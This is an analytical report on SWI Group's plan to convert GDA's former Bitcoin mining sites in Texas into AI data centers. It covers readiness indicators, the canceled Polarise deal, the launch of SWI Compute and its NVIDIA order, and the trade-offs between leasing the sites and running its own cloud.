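GDA had one of the largest power portfolios of any miner when SWI bought its first shares, but SWI named no AI customer for it. In that respect GDA resembled Bitfarms more than Core Scientific, which had CoreWeave's commitment before starting work at Denton. GDA also had divided ownership, as Bitfarms did. SWI removed that obstacle by buying control within about two months, much faster than Bitfarms settled its own dispute.

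GDA's three large Texas sites are big enough to compare with the successful conversions. The other 12 are, on average, about the size of Hyperscale Data's Michigan site. But comparing the large sites with Childress or Denton assumes that they already have their power. IREN's land and grid connections are unusually secure, while GDA may still be waiting for much of its power and may not own the land at Pyote.

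SWI had no finished data center of its own, though Core Scientific also had little experience building for AI when it started. But Core Scientific had CoreWeave's money for construction, and IREN could raise billions of dollars on the stock and bond markets. SWI would have to negotiate similar help from a tenant or find more of the money itself.

Customers now pay more for computing and put up more cash in advance than when those companies began. Roberts told analysts that a developer who starts looking for large amounts of power now would wait until the 2030s to get it, which favors companies that already have power. But he was also cutting spending, and Microsoft was reportedly checking its smaller suppliers more carefully, so a new landlord with no record of delivery can expect close scrutiny.

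SWI has promised to bring 900 MW to market within two years, which would be very fast by the standard of earlier conversions. About 692 MW of that would be available for computing, so SWI would have to deliver an average of 29 MW a month. Core Scientific averaged 15 MW a month between its first agreement with CoreWeave and November 2026. In about the last seven months of that period, it added 260 MW, or about 37 MW a month, but it reached that pace only after two years of signing leases, ordering equipment and building at several sites at once.

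## How far the Genesis conversion has got

By early December 2026, SWI Group had taken control of GDA, renamed it and said several times that its sites would run AI. It had not announced a tenant, an equipment order or a construction loan for any of the sites. The first AI computers SWI has ordered are probably for a campus near Cambridge, England, where it plans to start operating by the end of 2027.

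### Signs that a conversion is real

Announcing a conversion costs almost nothing. A good test of how serious the owner is, therefore, is how much it would lose by dropping the plan. The table lists eight signs, from weakest to strongest:

| Sign | What the owner would lose by dropping the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Statement of intent | Almost nothing |
| Named site, with a size and a date | Some credibility |
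| Permit application or request to change the grid connection | Fees, deposits and months of engineering |
| Equipment order | Deposits, though other buyers may want the equipment |
| Signed tenant | Future rent, and possibly damages |
| Closed construction finance | Fees, interest and the owner's own money already spent |
| Mining stopped | Income from mining |
| First AI load running | The cost of a finished data hall |

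A company can name a site and never build there, as apparently happened with GDA's planned mine in Boden, Sweden. Filings are better evidence because they cost more to prepare and an owner can't easily keep them secret. Plans for Denton, for example, appeared in a Texas building register in 2024. An application to install dozens of diesel generators at a mine would be especially strong evidence of a conversion, because most mines have none. Changes to a grid connection are harder to spot because utilities usually keep customer agreements confidential.

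A tenant and a loan are much stronger signs, partly because both the tenant and the lender will have checked the site. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026), a December roundup of new deals, also focuses on access to power, customer commitments and financing. But the loan has to be large enough to pay for the whole project, and Riot's temporary loan for Rockdale would cover only about a quarter of the likely cost.

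The steps of a conversion don't always happen in the same order. Core Scientific secured the main equipment for Pecos before it had a tenant, and IREN started building Horizon 1 without one. Stopping mining is strong evidence of a conversion only when mining is profitable. At December's low hashprice, the owner of an idle mine might just be waiting for Bitcoin to recover.

### Where the Genesis sites stand

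The table compares the Genesis sites with SWI's two most advanced European projects. "None announced" means there is no public evidence, and SWI may have done more than it has disclosed.

| Sign | Genesis sites | Cambridge, UK | Dublin, Ireland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of intent | June 2026 | June 2025 | By June 2025 |
| Size and date | 900 MW at three Texas sites within two years | 30 MW by the end of 2027 | 16 MW in late 2026 |
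| Permits and grid | Not known | 530 MW of power secured | 16 MW of power secured, environmental filings made |
| Equipment order | None announced | About $1 billion of NVIDIA systems, probably for this site | None announced |
| Signed tenant | None announced | None announced for the site | A hyperscaler, for all 179 MW |
| Closed construction finance | None announced | None announced | None announced |
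| Mining stopped | None announced | Not a mine | Not a mine |
| First AI load | None announced | Planned for 2027 | Due in late 2026 |

The Genesis conversion is at an early stage. SWI has said it intends to convert the sites and has given a total size and a deadline for the three large ones in Texas, but it has not published a schedule for each site.

SWI hadn't announced a lease for hundreds of megawatts in Texas, so it probably hadn't signed one. European Union law requires a listed company to publish, as soon as possible, information that could move its share price, although it may wait if, for example, publication would harm negotiations. A signed lease of that size would almost certainly qualify. A building permit or a deposit on a transformer might not, so SWI could have either without having announced it. SWI has also been slow to give details before. It announced in February that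 it had agreed to buy the GDA shares but didn't name the company until June.

Permits are the biggest unknown. SWI mentioned none in its August announcements, but state and county records in Texas and the Carolinas, or Swedish authorities' files, could contain applications it never publicized.

Little has emerged about individual sites. Data Center Map now lists Pyote under AiOnX's name, and Baxtel lists planned expansions at Rowdy through 2029, but neither entry is evidence of construction. SWI has given no separate plans for the smaller mines in Texas and the Carolinas.

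SWI Group's plans for the Swedish sites are unclear. In August, it described the renamed company as its "US-focused" infrastructure business, and in October it left Sweden out of a list of its European campuses. It may sell the Swedish mines, keep mining there or use them for a small AI cloud. The cold climate would make cooling cheap, but the only Swedish site with a published capacity has just 8 MW.

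SWI's two-year target for Texas is doubtful because electrical equipment takes so long to arrive. SWI gave the target in its annual report in spring 2026, which puts the deadline at about spring 2028. If it ordered transformers and switchgear in January 2027 and they took 12 to 24 months to arrive, it would have a few months at most to install and test them. SWI could finish sooner if it has already ordered equipment or if some of the existing substations can carry the new load, but it would still be hard to finish all 900 MW on time.

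### A new name and a canceled purchase

SWI has made more visible progress on an AI cloud business, which it first planned to buy. In February 2026, it agreed to buy a majority stake in the German company Polarise and committed another €1 billion to new sites and NVIDIA GPUs. Polarise would have brought 15 years of experience, which SWI needed because it had never run a cloud, and AiOnX would have supplied the sites.

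The plan was still in place in spring, when SWI Group presented Polarise and the American purchase in its annual results as complementary parts of a "vertically integrated" computing business. In such a business, one company owns several stages of production, here from the land and power to the computing that customers buy.

By August, SWI had changed course. It announced on the 13th that it would rename GDA as SWI Digital, and it was using the new name by the end of the month. The change may help to attract AI customers, but on the scale above it counts only as a statement of intent.

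In the same announcement, SWI Group said it had "determined to not pursue completion" of the Polarise purchase as planned. It would instead provide financing, presumably a loan, to help Polarise's founders reorganize their company. Twelve days later, it reissued the announcement in friendlier terms, saying the two companies had "mutually agreed" not to go ahead and the money would speed up Polarise's expansion. SWI didn't explain the change, give the size of the financing or say what had happened to the €1 billion.

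By lending to Polarise instead of becoming its majority owner, SWI gave up direct control of the company's staff and systems. SWI said it would develop its cloud in-house. This saves the cost of the acquisition but probably makes the cloud harder to launch. SWI described its team as "highly experienced", though it had yet to open a data center.

On 31 August, SWI became a Preferred Partner in NVIDIA's Cloud Partner program, a status that Polarise already had. SWI says membership gives it access to NVIDIA's reference designs and tested equipment configurations. These should reduce the risk of design mistakes, and NVIDIA's approval may reassure some customers. But SWI did not claim that NVIDIA had reserved chips for it or promised to send it customers. NVIDIA also benefits when more companies buy its GPUs.

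George summed up the plan in that announcement: "first came land, power, shell; now chips, tokens and applications." Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. So George wants SWI to sell the output of AI models as well as buildings and computing.

### SWI Compute starts in Europe

SWI Group launched its cloud business, SWI Compute, on 26 October. The company promised in the headline of its announcement, *SWI Compute tritt aus dem Stealth-Modus hervor* (2026), to turn gigawatts of power into NVIDIA "AI factories", starting in Europe. NVIDIA uses this term for data centers built to run AI.

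SWI said it had ordered about $1 billion of NVIDIA systems, according to EconoTimes' *SWI Compute Orders About $1 Billion in NVIDIA Systems, Plans UK Factory* (2026). It plans to open a first 30 MW phase at Cambridge by the end of 2027, with nearly 7,000 GPUs and 3,500 CPUs. Customers will be able to reserve computing in advance or rent it on demand.

These figures are consistent. Six of Supermicro's 5 MW units of Vera Rubin racks would use exactly 30 MW and contain 6,912 GPUs and 3,456 CPUs, so SWI has probably chosen Vera Rubin or something very similar and worked out the design in some detail.

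The $1 billion order also leaves little equipment for the American sites. It would equip 34 to 37 MW if chips and networking cost the same $27 million to $29 million per MW as they do elsewhere. The Cambridge phase would use nearly all of that, and SWI expects other European locations to start operating in the fourth quarter of 2027 too.

An order that large is a serious commitment if SWI can't cancel it cheaply. In a post on 21 October, NVIDIA named SWI Compute among the companies developing or expanding regional AI infrastructure, but it did not confirm the order's size or the British timetable. The order is slightly larger than SWI's €800 million share issue that month. SWI will probably need loans or customer prepayments to pay for it, and any of its own money it spends on chips for Cambridge won't be available for construction in Texas.

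SWI Compute also said that an American AI inference platform, which runs trained models for users, had contracted for capacity. SWI did not disclose the customer's name, the size or length of the contract, or the location of the computers. The capacity is probably in Europe, where SWI Compute is opening its first sites, so the contract is not evidence that a Genesis site has a tenant.

The launch included a much larger goal of 2.3 GW of AI factory capacity by 2029. Even if SWI has until the end of that year, it would need to add about 60 MW a month from the launch. Core Scientific added about 37 MW a month in its fastest recent period. If SWI built the data centers and bought all the chips itself, it would spend $85 billion to $94 billion on 2.3 GW, compared with its adjusted net asset value of €2.3 billion in June.

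It is unclear how much of the 2.3 GW would be in the United States. AiOnX's five European projects have a combined target of almost exactly 2.3 GW, so SWI could reach its goal without converting any mines. That would be difficult, because a hyperscaler has leased the Dublin site and AiOnX had not yet secured power for about a quarter of the total.

SWI also said it had access to up to 3.6 GW at 24 sites. Genesis's 15 sites and AiOnX's five make 20. The other four may include undeveloped land in Texas or new locations in Europe. But the total was also 3.6 GW in June, so either those four have little power or SWI has reduced its figures for some of the other sites.

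### A landlord or an AI cloud in Texas

According to press reports, George has "zero interest" in mining and hopes to serve major cloud providers. That rules out keeping GDA as a Bitcoin company for long, though the mines may keep running while SWI prepares the sites. It's unclear whether SWI will lease the buildings to a hyperscaler, as AiOnX did in Dublin, or run its own cloud in them, perhaps with the same hyperscaler as a customer.

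SWI has taken steps toward becoming both a landlord and a cloud operator. It calls the three large Texas sites "hyperscaler-grade", and in September it reported advanced talks with hyperscalers and AI developers, which suggests it may lease out data centers. The NVIDIA partnership and SWI Compute are signs that it may also run its own cloud service. In the headline of its half-year results, SWI Group (2026) described itself as becoming "a global AI infrastructure and compute platform", which covers both roles.

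SWI argued in August that owning every layer lets it "capture value at each layer". The argument has some merit, since IREN's contract with Microsoft pays about five times as much per megawatt as a typical lease. A company with its own cloud can also use sites too small for a hyperscaler, and it doesn't have to leave a finished building empty while it looks for a tenant.

One objection to SWI running its own cloud is the cost of the chips. Suppose SWI converted the three large Texas sites and kept a tenth of the computing capacity, about 69 MW, for its cloud. It would need $1.9 billion to $2.0 billion for chips and networking. At IREN's price, the cloud would bring in about $670 million a year, compared with $129 million if SWI leased out the same space at Beacon Point's average rent. Paying for the chips over five years would take about $400 million a year, leaving roughly $270 million.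 SWI would also have to pay for electricity and staff, which a tenant would cover under a lease. The cloud would still earn more than leasing, as long as customers kept the chips in use and paid a good price.

Another objection is that SWI would compete with its own tenants. An AI cloud such as Fluidstack or Nscale might hesitate to lease from a landlord that sells computing to the same kinds of customers, because the landlord could keep the best halls for itself or learn too much about the tenant's equipment and plans. Hyperscalers have less to fear from a small rival, and Microsoft's contract with IREN suggests they care more about getting computing quickly. The conflict would therefore matter most if SWI failed to sign a hyperscaler and had to look for smaller tenants.

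Owning both businesses also concentrates the risk. If demand for AI computing fell, SWI's tenants might struggle to pay their rent at the same time as its own GPUs became harder to rent out.

A sensible compromise would be to lease the large Texas sites to hyperscalers, use the rent to support construction loans, and try the cloud on a small scale first. SWI's actions so far are consistent with that, since its first cloud phase is only 30 MW and it is still talking to hyperscalers. It can postpone the Texas decision because both kinds of data center need the same grid connection and much of the same electrical equipment. But it must choose before it finishes designing the halls, because a hyperscaler will want to set its own requirements for cooling, backup power and the network.
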